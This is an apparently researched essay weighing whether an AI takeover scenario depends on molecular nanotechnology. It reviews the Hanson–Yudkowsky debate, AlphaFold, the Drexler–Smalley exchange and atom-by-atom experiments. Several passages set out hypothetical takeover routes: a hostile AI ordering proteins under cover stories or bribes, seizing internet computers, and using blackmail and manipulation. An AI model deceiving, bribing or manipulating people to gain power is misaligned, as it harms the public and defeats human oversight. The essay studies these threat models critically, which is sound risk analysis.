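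This is a strong answer to the claim that an AI could know the right theory after three frames. Yudkowsky claimed less, writing only that the AI would be considering general relativity, but an engineer cannot do much with a list of theories that happens to include the right one. A summary reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* makes the more modest claim that good enough analysts could get something like Galileo's law, that falling things accelerate steadily, from one or two frames. Even this is optimistic, because two frames give one average speed, three give one estimate of the acceleration, and checking whether the acceleration is steady takes a fourth.

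titotal acknowledged that an AI trying to build nanotechnology would be in a much better position. It could read physics textbooks and a century of results in chemistry and biology, so it would already know the general laws. It would lack facts about how particular molecules behave in particular conditions. Some of those facts may be scattered across papers that no one person has read together, and others may remain unknown until someone does the experiment.

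Nobody knows how much an outstanding mind could discover from existing data alone, but researchers can test it. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes giving an AI only the data people had before a famous breakthrough, such as relativity, and checking whether it can make the breakthrough. For molecular engineering, a similar test could hide everything scientists learned about some family of proteins after a certain date. Counting the rounds of experiments the AI needed before its designs worked would give a direct estimate of *n*, the number on which the timetable depends.

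### Hanson's case against a lone inventor

Hanson's main objection in the debate was about how innovation happens. He imagined a company called UberTool that secretly used its tools to improve those same tools until it could take over most of the world's industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the first computer mouse and early versions of hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood unusually early what computers could do, and he had a skilled team working on tools to improve its own work. But the team did not pull ahead of others, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson didn't think a few more key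 insights would have made much difference, because he believed most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who make and use the tools.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not improved the human brains doing most of the work, whereas an AI could rewrite its own mind. He also thought human scientists waste so much effort on false leads and silly ideas that fixing these faults would make the thinking part of science at least a thousand times as fast. Hanson replied that noticing that a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't mean you know how to make a car. Even if Yudkowsky was right, the thousandfold gain would shorten only the thinking time in the formula.

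They also argued briefly about the protein route. Hanson wrote that an AI would find it harder to build what it needed in secret if manufacturing was spread among many suppliers. Yudkowsky thought a moderately superhuman AI would have no trouble inventing cover stories or paying bribes, and that an order for proteins would not arouse suspicion. Hanson remarked that it might take more than a few mail-order proteins to take over the world. Yudkowsky asked why more would be needed, since ribosomes are fairly general molecular factories and can copy themselves.

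But a ribosome makes only chains of amino acids, and it relies on many other parts of the cell for materials, energy and help in making new ribosomes. An AI that ordered ribosomes could make more proteins, which is useful but far from building Drexler's assemblers.

Hanson said he was only pointing out how much intelligence Yudkowsky was assuming. A week-old machine that had visibly done nothing but order some proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's combined. In a later exchange, Yudkowsky said he expected it to take some years to get an AI to the critical point, after which it would still have to improve between a hundred and a million times to reach nanotechnology. So the AI would be older than a week, but Hanson was right that on such a short timetable it would have to do most of the difficult work by thinking.

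The growth of the internet has weakened Hanson's objection in one way. Many of the small insights that engineers rely on are now in papers, manuals and online discussions, and AI companies train their models on enormous amounts of this text. One AI can therefore draw on the work of a large community without belonging to it. But people have never written down all their practical knowledge, and a company that depends on a trade secret has good reason not to write it down.

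### AlphaFold and protein design

Since 1994, researchers have tested methods for predicting the shapes of proteins in a contest called CASP. Organisers give them the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 got a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable to experimental results. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, its developers reported a median error of about 0.1 nanometres in the position of a protein's backbone, less than the width of an atom. The next best method's error was nearly three times as large.

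By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Scientists still have trouble predicting the structures of proteins that change shape or have no fixed shape, but AlphaFold largely solved the problem for most single, stable proteins. Biochemists could not do this when Drexler wrote *Engines*.

AlphaFold is evidence for both sides of the argument about experiments. It relies on patterns in known protein structures instead of simulating every movement of every atom, so people who thought the problem was hopeless because simulation would take too much computation were wrong. But laboratories had spent about half a century working out the roughly 170,000 structures it learned from, and it also needed the sequences of many related proteins. Thousands of scientists supplied the data and one company's team made the breakthrough, so Hanson and Yudkowsky could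 both have found support in it.

Molecular nanotechnology did not follow, for good reasons. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a given amino acid chain, but an engineer has to find a chain that will do a particular job. A protein can also have the right shape and do nothing useful, because its job may depend on how it moves, what it sticks to and what else is in the mixture. Even a collection of working proteins is not yet a machine that can build other machines.

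Researchers have made rapid progress on the first two of these problems. In 2003 the biochemist David Baker's group designed a protein with a shape not known in nature, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's developers. A 2025 paper introducing BindCraft, a program that uses AlphaFold to design proteins that stick to chosen targets, reported that 10% to 100% of the program's designs worked, depending on the target. Before such tools, researchers often had to test thousands of designs to find one that worked.

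Success rates like these could greatly reduce the number of experiments that must be done one after another. Suppose a simple machine needs twenty different proteins and each design has a 50% chance of working. If the AI orders one design for each part, the chance that all twenty work is about one in a million. If it orders ten designs for each part, 200 in all, it has about a 98% chance of getting at least one working version of every part in a single round. But this assumes that failures are independent, that a machine part is no harder to design than a protein that sticks to something, and that parts that work separately will also work together. Yudkowsky's own remarks about debugging cast doubt on the last assumption.

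Enzymes are a harder test, because they have to guide a chemical reaction as well as hold on to a molecule. In 2025 Baker's group reported new enzymes for a reaction with several steps, and the measured structures matched the designs to within about a tenth of a nanometre. That year another team, led from the Weizmann Institute in Israel, reported an enzyme for a reaction that no known natural enzyme evolved to carry out. After a further change to the design, it performed about 30 reactions a second, comparable to many natural enzymes. This is a big improvement on earlier designs, but it is about 30,000 times slower than the million operations a second that Drexler assumed for an assembler arm. He also assumed that the arm would do a different operation whenever its instructions changed, whereas the enzyme does only one reaction.

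### Laboratories run by AI

AI systems have also begun to run experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the language model GPT-5 had cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. GPT-5 planned experiments for an automated laboratory, which tried more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients in six rounds. In the formula, each round counts as one experiment, so the total is six. A project that can run thousands of tests at once may need far fewer rounds than one that must run them one at a time. But GPT-5 was improving a process that already worked, the result was easy to measure, and people still helped run the laboratory.

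An earlier project shows what can go wrong when the result is harder to measure. In 2023 researchers reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists examined the data and argued that the lab's software had misidentified many of the products and that the lab had made no new materials. If they were right, the software had counted failures as successes. An AI that built its second generation of molecular machines on a similar mistake might need many more rounds to discover it, and Drexler's assumption that broken parts fail visibly would be wrong in practice.

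### Did AlphaFold disprove the protein route?

If Yudkowsky's 2001 sentence means that solving protein folding would be enough to get nanotechnology, AlphaFold is strong evidence against it. He could answer that he was writing about a superintelligence, which would have many other abilities. AlphaFold has no goals and cannot place an order, plan a series of machines or work out why a mixture failed.

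A better defence of the 2008 version is that it required an AI that could design proteins to do specific jobs together in a complicated chemical system, and predicting shapes is only one part of that. This is a fair reading of Yudkowsky's chapter, but it makes his argument less informative, because it assumes the AI can design a complete set of working parts for a molecular factory, which is most of what sceptics doubt. The chapter gives reasons to think a superintelligence would be very good at design, but it doesn't show that existing data would be enough to design those parts in one or two attempts.

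Progress since 2020 has made the first stage of the route much easier to believe. A more capable AI with good design tools and an automated laboratory might produce a set of useful protein machines in a few rounds of design and testing, perhaps within weeks. Later stages are harder to estimate. AlphaFold could learn from 170,000 known structures because cells had been making proteins for billions of years and scientists had been studying them for decades. No such collection exists for assemblers or for the intermediate machines needed to get from proteins to them, so an AI would have to design these without examples or make the first examples itself.

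## Was the nanotechnology they relied on physically possible?

Richard Smalley of Rice University, the best-known chemist to examine whether Drexler's assemblers could exist, concluded that they could not. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are closed cages of carbon atoms. He read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later told Drexler that the book had prompted his own work in nanotechnology. By 2001 he was a leading advocate of government research in the field, and he thought talk of runaway nanobots was endangering public support for that research.

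### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley made his case in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He asked how soon people would see the tiny robots Drexler had imagined, and answered "never".

The electrons that bond two atoms also respond to other atoms nearby, so a machine that pushes a new atom into place disturbs its neighbours. Smalley reasoned that the machine would have to control all of these atoms at once, and he imagined a separate manipulator arm for each. He thought an ordinary reaction involved five to fifteen atoms moving together in a space about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) across.

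The "fat fingers" problem is that so many arms would not fit. Their fingers would be made of atoms too, so they couldn't be much thinner than the things they handle. Even a finger made from a single chain of carbon atoms would be about a third of a nanometre wide. At most nine could fit side by side over a square nanometre, and a chain that thin would be too limp to push anything.

The chemist Richard Smalley argued that an assembler's fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too thick to all fit around the site of a reaction. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that a finger has to bond to an atom to carry it, and may then be unable to release it in the right place. He considered both problems fundamental.

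Drexler and seven colleagues published a reply, *A Debate About Assemblers*, the same year. Two of them, Freitas and Merkle, later gave a detailed version of it in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They pointed out that many reactions involve only two reactants. A surface can hold one while a single probe tip carries the other, and the remaining atoms need no fingers because their existing bonds keep them in place. If space was still too tight, chemists could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms in the ordinary way, and the machine would only have to join them.

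They also had a working example in the ribosome, which builds proteins to an exact design without handling individual atoms and releases them without difficulty.

A tool for building diamond would need some other way to let go, and Stephen Walch and Merkle had calculated one in 1998. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* describes the steps:

1. The tool holds a carbon atom by a double bond, which has two components.
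2. It presses the atom against a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, and the atom bonds to them. According to the calculation, no energy barrier stands in the way.
3. The tool twists through 90 degrees, which breaks one component of the double bond.
4. The tool pulls away, which breaks the other component and leaves the atom on the surface.

The reply refutes the fat fingers objection as Smalley stated it, because he was attacking a design nobody had proposed. It also shows that stickiness doesn't rule out every kind of positional assembly. It doesn't show that a real diamond tool would behave as calculated, and a factory would need many more reactions than this one.

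### The letters of 2003

On 16 April 2003 Drexler sent Smalley an open letter. According to the Foresight Institute, copies went to several dozen leading researchers, decision makers and journalists. Drexler called the fingers a straw man and wrote that he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, not separate atoms, and that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, needed no such fingers. He asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review.

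Smalley promised an answer within weeks but had not sent one by July, when Drexler wrote again. In *Toward closure* (2003), Drexler pointed out that Smalley had told the US Senate in 1999 that people would learn to build things one atom at a time. Smalley wrote in 2001 that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers", but in March 2003 he again described the ultimate nanotechnology as building one atom at a time. Drexler took the 2003 description as a retraction. Smalley may have been using the phrase loosely, since chemists often control where every atom ends up without gripping any of them.

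*Chemical & Engineering News* printed the April letter on 1 December with three new ones, two by Smalley and one by Drexler. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

In his first letter, Smalley argued that larger building blocks would make the finger problem worse, because each block has more atoms to control. He then discussed the comparison with enzymes, which are usually large proteins with a pocket that holds the reacting molecules in the right position and surrounds them with chemical groups that help them react. Smalley agreed that a tool like this could do precise chemistry, but he asked where a nanobot would get its enzymes, whether it would contain a living cell to make them, and how it would detect a damaged one.

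Smalley's larger objection was that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water and so can't build anything that is chemically unstable in it. Water helps a protein fold into its working shape, largely by driving the oily parts of the chain to the inside, and it surrounds and stabilizes electrically charged groups. Living things make an enormous variety of substances, but not crystals of silicon, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. Smalley asked how a machine limited to the chemistry of life could make a laser or a computer memory. He said an equally versatile chemistry without water had "eluded us for centuries", and asked Drexler to describe it if he had one in mind.

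Drexler replied that his factories would contain computers, conveyors and positioning devices of various sizes, not enzymes, living cells or swarms of nanobots. A positioning device would bring each reactive molecule to the chosen site and keep it away from other sites. Chemical groups built into the tool next to the reactive part could imitate the useful effects of a solvent. He expected each device to perform about a million steps a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer.

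As in 1986, Drexler expected engineers to use simple molecular machines to build better ones. The engineers would make the first machines by self-assembly, in which molecules come together in a liquid without outside guidance. He thought the project needed a coordinated engineering effort, because separate research projects would never produce parts that worked together.

Smalley's last letter was angrier. He wrote that Drexler had gone back to a "mechanical world" where atoms go wherever a program sends them. He argued that many atoms have to shift in a particular coordinated way during a reaction, and an arm can push in only a few directions. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. Drexler had said that engineers could then change the conditions or choose a different product. Smalley answered that he had never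 seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions would be anything but "a very, very short list".

Smalley still believed that precise control required something like an enzyme, which would need a liquid, so the products could not be much more varied than those of biology. He ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children," and described essays on nanotechnology that pupils had written for a school visit near Houston. Nearly half of the thirty best assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them.

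### Which points did they answer?

Smalley thought precise chemistry had to take place in water because he believed enzymes work only there, but he was wrong about enzymes. The Foresight Institute pointed out that A. Zaks and A. M. Klibanov had reported in 1984 that many enzymes also work in organic solvents, and that a few even act on vapours. But enzymes in solvents still carry out much the same kinds of reaction as they do in water, and none of these reactions builds diamond or crystalline silicon. Drexler's supporters had refuted Smalley's argument that precise chemistry is limited to what can be made in water, but they had not shown that Drexler's factories could make anything more.

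Smalley's best point was about the list of reactions, and Drexler did not really answer it. He referred to *Nanosystems* and to the great variety of things chemists already make by other methods. The question came up again at a public debate at the University of Nottingham in August 2005, published as *Nanotechnology: radical new science or plus ça change?* (2005). Trevor Rayment, an audience member, asked whether there was any known chemistry for building something atom by atom. John Storrs Hall, who was designing such machines at Nanorex, said the best so far was a paper on carbon transfer by Damian Allis and Drexler, which he called "fairly preliminary stuff".

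The length of the list matters because a factory has to repeat its reactions many times. If each step works 99% of the time, a part that takes 100 steps comes out perfect about 37% of the time, and one that takes 1,000 steps comes out perfect about once in 23,000 attempts. To have a 37% chance of building Drexler's billion-atom replicator without a mistake, a machine placing one atom per step would have to average no more than one error per billion steps. The real requirement would be less strict, because a factory could test small parts and throw away the bad ones, and a good design would tolerate some faults. But chemists don't normally expect anything like this reliability from a reaction.

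Smalley ignored most of what Drexler wrote about factories. He kept arguing against a self-replicating nanobot after Drexler had told him that the current designs did not include one.

Freitas and Merkle were right that impossibility is much harder to prove than feasibility. One working design is enough to show that something can be done, whereas Smalley would have had to rule out every design, including those nobody had thought of, and he did not come close. The New Atlantis (2004) went further and reported that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. That was a fair description of the published criticism, but a design that nobody has refuted may still fail when someone tries to build it.

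### What do living cells prove?

The physicist Richard Jones made a better argument against Drexler at the Nottingham debate. He accepted that sophisticated molecular machines are possible, because cells are full of them. But the machines in cells are soft and work in water, and he did not think they proved that hard machines made of diamond would work too.

The two kinds of machine deal with heat in opposite ways. Heat makes every small part jitter. If a part is held in place as though by a spring of stiffness *s*, it typically strays in any one direction by:

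√(*kT*/*s*)

Here *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness *s* of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres, while one with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre strays by about 0.2 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so only the stiffer arm could reliably hit one atom and miss the next.

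Drexler wanted the stiffest materials available to limit the effects of thermal jitter, whereas cells use floppy materials and exploit the jitter. Jones gave the example of muscle, where collisions with the surrounding water make the working molecules change shape. He also mentioned ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the molecule cells use as fuel and is more than 95% efficient at converting energy. Jones expected a radical nanotechnology that borrowed from nature, and thought a real nanobot would look something like a bacterium.

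Hall replied that ATP synthase has a rotating shaft and an electric motor, and that some bacteria have propellers. Larger animals have nothing like this, so he suggested that the molecular scale might be especially well suited to mechanical engineering. The bacterial propeller's motor does look like an engineered machine. Chemistry World's *Viewing a bacterial flagellar motor in atomic detail* describes one about 26 nanometres across, with 175 subunits. But the article treats the motor as an exception among the cell's machines, not as evidence that engineers can simply shrink ordinary mechanisms.

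Jones could imagine Drexler's machines working in an extremely good vacuum at three degrees above absolute zero, but he doubted that anyone could keep them clean anywhere else. The bare surfaces that let a tool form bonds would also react with stray molecules, and one caught between two moving parts could set off further unwanted reactions. David Forrest, president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, thought an atomically precise factory could be sealed well enough. He conceded that existing technology could not do this, so the first machines would have to work without the protection that later ones could build for themselves.

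The computer models were also in doubt. Peter Feibelman, another member of the audience, said that the simplified formulas used to simulate forces between atoms were typically terrible, and that nobody could tell whether a simulation meant anything until experiments had checked it. Hall largely agreed. The existing formulas were meant for chemistry in solution, so he was developing a new one, but he would not trust his life to it until somebody had tested it. A molecular gear can therefore run smoothly in a simulation and fail in reality under the known laws of physics. This weakens the defence Yudkowsky suggested on Drexler's behalf in *Is Molecular Nanotechnology "Scientific"?*, that anyone who says nanomachines cannot work must be inventing new physics.

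### Factories without free-roaming replicators

In June 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in the Institute of Physics journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that large-scale manufacturing did not require the small, free-floating replicators of *Engines*, and that simple robot arms fixed in a larger factory would be more practical. The institute's press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), explained that an arm taken out of such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. The factory would need purified chemicals and would be about as mobile as a desktop printer.

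A runaway replicator would have to carry a complete set of instructions, move around, and turn living matter into parts. Phoenix and Drexler thought manufacturers would have no reason to combine these abilities in one tiny machine. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the scenario an "obsolete distraction". He wished he had described desktop factories sooner and given the scenario a less catchy name than "grey goo", such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".

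The word "exponential" in the paper's title refers to growth by doubling. One factory can still make a second, and those two can make two more. The design makes accidents much less likely but does little about deliberate misuse, which Phoenix wanted policymakers to treat as the main concern. He pointed out that a convenient factory could produce powerful weapons in unprecedented quantities without the weapons copying themselves.

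The paper also shows how much the proposal Smalley criticized had changed. Someone could agree with him that self-replicating nanobots would never exist and still expect nanofactories. But both designs depend on mechanosynthesis, so the change did not answer his doubts about chemistry.

### The official reviews

Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering studied nanotechnology together in 2003 and 2004. Many of the scientists and engineers at a workshop they held thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). The final report, *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* (2004), concluded more cautiously that there was no evidence anyone would develop self-replicating mechanical nanomachines in the foreseeable future. The two academies were much more concerned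 about whether tiny manufactured particles might harm people who inhaled them. Their finding about nanomachines covers only replicators in the foreseeable future, so it does not rule out Drexler's stationary factories.

The US National Research Council looked at the factories more directly in *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Its committee had been asked only whether molecular self-assembly could be used for manufacturing. In the chapter *Molecular Self-Assembly*, it answered yes for materials and simple devices, since companies already made semi-permeable membranes and medical sensors this way. It did not expect simple self-assembly to produce very complex objects, because the process cannot correct errors, and the chance of a serious one grows with the number of parts.

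The committee then chose to consider a broader question, whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision. It noted that Drexler's kind of machinery would need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency to make large objects. Supporters had published technical arguments that these were attainable. The National Research Council concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that such systems could eventually achieve "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It also concluded that no one could predict with confidence how complex or perfect the products would be, or which research would lead to such systems.

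The committee recommended funding researchers who could run experiments to supply "ground truth" for the theoretical models. The Foresight Institute was fairly pleased, since it also wanted proof-of-principle studies and considered some earlier reports from Washington worse.

Neither review endorsed Smalley's claim of impossibility or Drexler's confidence. The American review is more useful because it identifies the quantities that somebody would have to measure. Of these, speed and error rate are the easiest to compare with what experimenters have achieved.

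### What have experimenters built one atom at a time?

Most of the experiments use a scanning probe microscope, which moves an extremely sharp tip across a surface, less than a nanometre away from it. Researchers built these microscopes to make images of atoms, then found that the tip could also move the atoms.

| Year | What the researchers did | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Wrote "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms on nickel | About 4 K |
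| 1999 | Bonded a carbon monoxide molecule to a single iron atom | 13 K |
| 2000 | Used a tip to carry out each step of a simple organic reaction | About 20 K |
| 2003 | Pulled a silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone | 78 K |
| 2004 | Put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal | Room temperature, then heating |
| 2008 | Wrote "Si" with 12 silicon atoms in a layer of tin | Room temperature |
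| 2016 | Stored about a kilobyte of data by moving gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms | 77 K |

Temperatures in kelvin count up from absolute zero, and room temperature is about 293 K.

Drexler's supporters most often cited the 1999 experiment by H. J. Lee and Wilson Ho. They used the tip to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule from a silver surface, carry it to an iron atom and release it there, and the two bonded. They could then add another. This is good evidence against the strong form of the sticky fingers objection, since a single tip picked up a molecule and released it in the right place. But Lee and Ho used electric current for both steps, so the result doesn't show that mechanical motion would have been enough. In the 2003 and 2008 experiments, researchers moved strongly bonded atoms by pressing on them, which is closer to what Drexler proposed.

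All of this was very slow. The 2008 team took about an hour and a half to place twelve atoms, or seven and a half minutes each. At that speed, a single tip would need about 14,000 years to place the billion atoms in Drexler's replicator. Drexler expected an assembler to do it in 1,000 seconds. Engineers could speed this up by automating the work and using many tips at once, but an assembler arm working at a million steps a second would be 450 million times as fast as the 2008 team's single tip.

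The National Research Council saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning surfaces one atom at a time, and calculated when chip factories might do it. The newest factories at the time could make wires as narrow as 90 nanometres. If that width halved every five years, it would take eight halvings, or forty years, to reach about 0.35 nanometres, roughly the scale of atoms. The committee did not treat this as a forecast, partly because silicon transistors stop working long before they are that small. Patterning flat surfaces atom by atom would also be far from building three-dimensional machines.

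### Diamond, on paper and in the laboratory

None of the experiments in the table built anything out of diamond, which Drexler's stiff machines would need. Theory was further ahead. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published calculations for a set of nine tools that could make diamond surfaces, carbon nanotubes and more copies of the tools themselves, starting from a few simple chemicals. They described 65 reaction sequences with 328 steps, and examined 354 ways the reactions could go wrong. They expected high reliability at 80 K and moderate reliability at room temperature.

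This is the most serious answer anyone has given to Smalley's remark about a very short list. The hundreds of steps are enough to build a range of structures and include ways to recharge the tools after use. But every step is a calculation that relies on approximate quantum chemistry and assumes the tip has exactly the intended structure, which experimenters found very hard to achieve.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who had publicly questioned Drexler's ideas, agreed to test some of them. In 2008 he received about £1.7 million in British public funding for five years of research. Diamond was difficult to work with, and his group got its clearest results with silicon. In 2011 the group reported using a tip to flip pairs of silicon atoms between two tilted positions by mechanical force alone, at about 5 K. This was precise mechanical control of chemical bonds, but the atoms stayed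 attached to the surface and the researchers built nothing with them.

In 2023 titotal reviewed the field in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots: deadly threat or dead-end?*, responding to Yudkowsky's use of the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" in his story about how an AI might kill everyone. titotal found a small group of theorists, a burst of papers in the 2000s, very few experiments and little progress afterwards. Nobody had demonstrated even the basic step of placing carbon on diamond with one of the proposed tools. He did not claim to have proved the machines impossible, but he thought people worried about AI were treating a stalled research programme as an established technology.

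Progress had been slower than supporters predicted. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), Kurzweil expected molecular assembly to be helping to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s. Freitas and Merkle had suggested that the first assembler might arrive between 2015 and 2019. They noted that 45 years had passed between the first hand-operated mechanical replicator, a set of blocks built in 1957, and the first automatic one, made of Lego in 2002. They then added 45 years to 1970 and 1974, when biologists had put together living amoebas from the parts of others. There is no reason to expect molecular replicators to take as long to develop as mechanical ones, so the failure of this forecast is weak evidence about whether assemblers are possible. Freitas and Merkle also thought the schedule depended more on funding than on technical difficulty, and hardly anyone funded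 the work.

A more encouraging result came in 2025 from CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company trying to develop mechanosynthesis. Its researchers addressed the problem of the unknown tip by reversing the usual arrangement. They fixed specially made molecules to a silicon surface and used them to image the tip. The same molecules could then react with the tip, so both sides of the reaction were in known positions. The team repeatedly removed single hydrogen atoms from the tip with a molecule that ended in two carbon atoms joined by a triple bond.

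Charles Musgrave, Merkle and two colleagues had proposed a hydrogen-removing tool with the same reactive group in 1991. The experiment supports one of the oldest calculations in the field, 34 years later. Removing hydrogen is also necessary for building diamond, because the hydrogen atoms that normally cover the surface keep anything else from bonding to it. The team still had to show that it could add carbon atoms, and do so thousands of times in a row without a mistake.

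### Machines made of DNA and protein

Researchers have made much faster progress with soft machines, the kind Jones favoured and Drexler wanted to start with. In 2006 Paul Rothemund showed how to fold a long strand of DNA into almost any flat shape, including a smiling face, by adding a couple of hundred short strands that pin it together. The shapes were about 100 nanometres across and assembled themselves by the billion in a drop of salt water. Ten years later, Jonas Funke and Hendrik Dietz used a DNA hinge to adjust the average distance between two molecules in steps as small as 0.04 nanometres, about a quarter of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

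Some of these devices do simple assembly work. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group built a DNA "walker" that moved past three stations. The researchers could set each station to give the walker a gold particle or not, which allowed them to make eight products. In 2018 a German team attached a 25-nanometre DNA arm to a base and turned it with computer-controlled electric fields that could point it in any direction. The arm moved particles but did not make chemical bonds between them.

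In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester reported a machine that does form bonds. It is a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a molecular thread, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them. This took about 36 hours, or 12 for each amino acid. A bacterial ribosome adds up to twenty a second, which is nearly a million times as fast. The order of the amino acids was also built into the thread, and the machine could use each thread only once, whereas a ribosome can read any message a cell gives it.

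Protein engineers have begun to design moving parts as well. In 2022 David Baker's group reported artificial proteins that assembled themselves into an axle inside a ring. The ring could sit at several angles around the axle, and heat moved it from one to another at random. Nothing drove it in one direction, so it was not yet a motor. Better protein design tools, including those that grew out of AlphaFold, should make such parts easier to produce.

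These results make the early part of Drexler's route look reasonable. Researchers can now design molecular structures that assemble themselves, move under outside control and, in a few cases, guide a reaction. The next step is harder because a soft machine would have to hold a reactive molecule steadily enough to build something stiffer than itself, probably in a liquid that would also react with the exposed bonds. Drexler's route and Yudkowsky's both depend on this step, and no one has yet reported a DNA or protein machine that can do it.

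## Does the danger from AI depend on nanotechnology?

If soft molecular machines can never build hard ones, a hostile AI could not follow the route Yudkowsky described in 2008, though it might still win in some other way. How much safer people would be depends on which parts of his argument needed nanotechnology, and he didn't separate those from the rest.

### How did AI risk writers deal with the doubts?

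Yudkowsky mostly left the doubts out of his two main texts. In *Creating Friendly AI* he cited *Engines of Creation*, *Nanosystems* and Freitas's paper on runaway replicators. He could not have cited Smalley's *Scientific American* article, which appeared three months later. His second text, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book, gives 2007 as the date of writing in one passage. By then Smalley and Drexler had exchanged their letters and the British and American academies had issued their reviews, so he could have used them. He cited *Nanosystems* and a 1996 paper by Merkle and Drexler, but neither Smalley nor the reviews. He also repeated Drexler's figure for the speed of molecular manipulators without mentioning that the National Research Council thought nobody could reliably predict that speed.

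Some of his readers did discuss the critics. In a 2013 thread on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had founded, one commenter pointed out that the American review had not treated Smalley's objections as decisive. The commenter also discounted Smalley's authority because he had endorsed a book rejecting evolution, reasoning that if Smalley underestimated what evolution could build out of molecules, he might have underestimated engineers too. That is a reason not to defer to Smalley, but it doesn't answer his question about the list of reliable reactions.

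GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) reported that academics paid Drexler's proposal little explicit attention, although they were researching technologies that might lead to it. So the shortage of published refutations is only weak evidence that he was right.

Yudkowsky also protected his argument by allowing for other technologies. When he wrote that a fast mind would think of molecular nanotechnology, he added "though there may be other ways", and he later described an unFriendly AI as having nanotechnology "or other rapid infrastructure". His argument therefore strictly requires only some means of acting on the world quickly and on a large scale. This makes it much harder for a chemist to refute, but it also replaces a proposal whose designs and numbers people can test with a category in which he named only one technology.

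One of his examples of a first-mover effect needs no nanotechnology. An AI takes over the internet's computers before any other AI can, then holds back its rivals through economic domination, covert action, blackmail or skilful manipulation. But elsewhere in the chapter he dismissed scenarios in which AIs behave like brilliant people, patenting inventions, making money on the stock market and leading political blocs. If AIs could do no more than that, he wrote, a hostile one would be "not much more of a threat than a hostile human genius". He expected a superintelligence to be more like a civilisation from centuries in the future, or like a human with a gun facing a wolf that can't understand what a gun is. Nanotechnology was his main example of a capability that such a mind might have and people did not.

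### One example among many

The 2013 thread began with *For FAI*, a complaint by a doctoral student in computational materials science who posted as leplen. Leplen accepted that a smarter-than-human AI could take over the world but thought that adding nanotechnology weakened the case. A scenario that requires both AI and nanotechnology can't be more probable than one that requires only AI, and leplen thought nanotechnology was the less likely of the two. Leplen compared building it to trying to assemble a particular Lego model by shaking a box of bricks while blindfolded. Leplen was nervous about showing AI writers' work to colleagues because the writers passed over such difficulties.

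Several people replied that nanotechnology was only an example. They argued that a superintelligence would invent some powerful technology or find a new use for an existing one, and that with a dozen possibilities it would probably succeed at one of them. Another reply was that nanotechnology was a lower bound on what an AI could do, so the argument required only that nanotechnology or something equally powerful was possible.

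Whether this defence works depends on how well an AI could do without nanotechnology. Let *m* be the chance that a hostile superintelligence could get nanotechnology quickly, *a* its chance of defeating humanity if it could, and *b* its chance if it could not. Its overall chance of winning is:

*ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*

Suppose *m* is 30% and *a* is 99%. If *b* is 90%, the overall chance is about 93%, and proving nanotechnology impossible would lower it only to 90%, so nanotechnology would be just an example. If *b* is 20%, the overall chance is about 44%, and the same proof would lower it to 20%. People who call nanotechnology an example are assuming that *b* is high, and they need to argue for that separately.

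Some argue by analogy that the danger does not depend on nanotechnology or any other particular method. A beginner who plays chess against the best program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Others compare the problem to computer security, where fixing each known weakness does not make a system safe, or to a chimpanzee who lists the ways humans might harm chimpanzees and concludes that none is serious. On this view, people cannot list the methods of something much cleverer than they are, so they should judge the danger from the power of intelligence in general.

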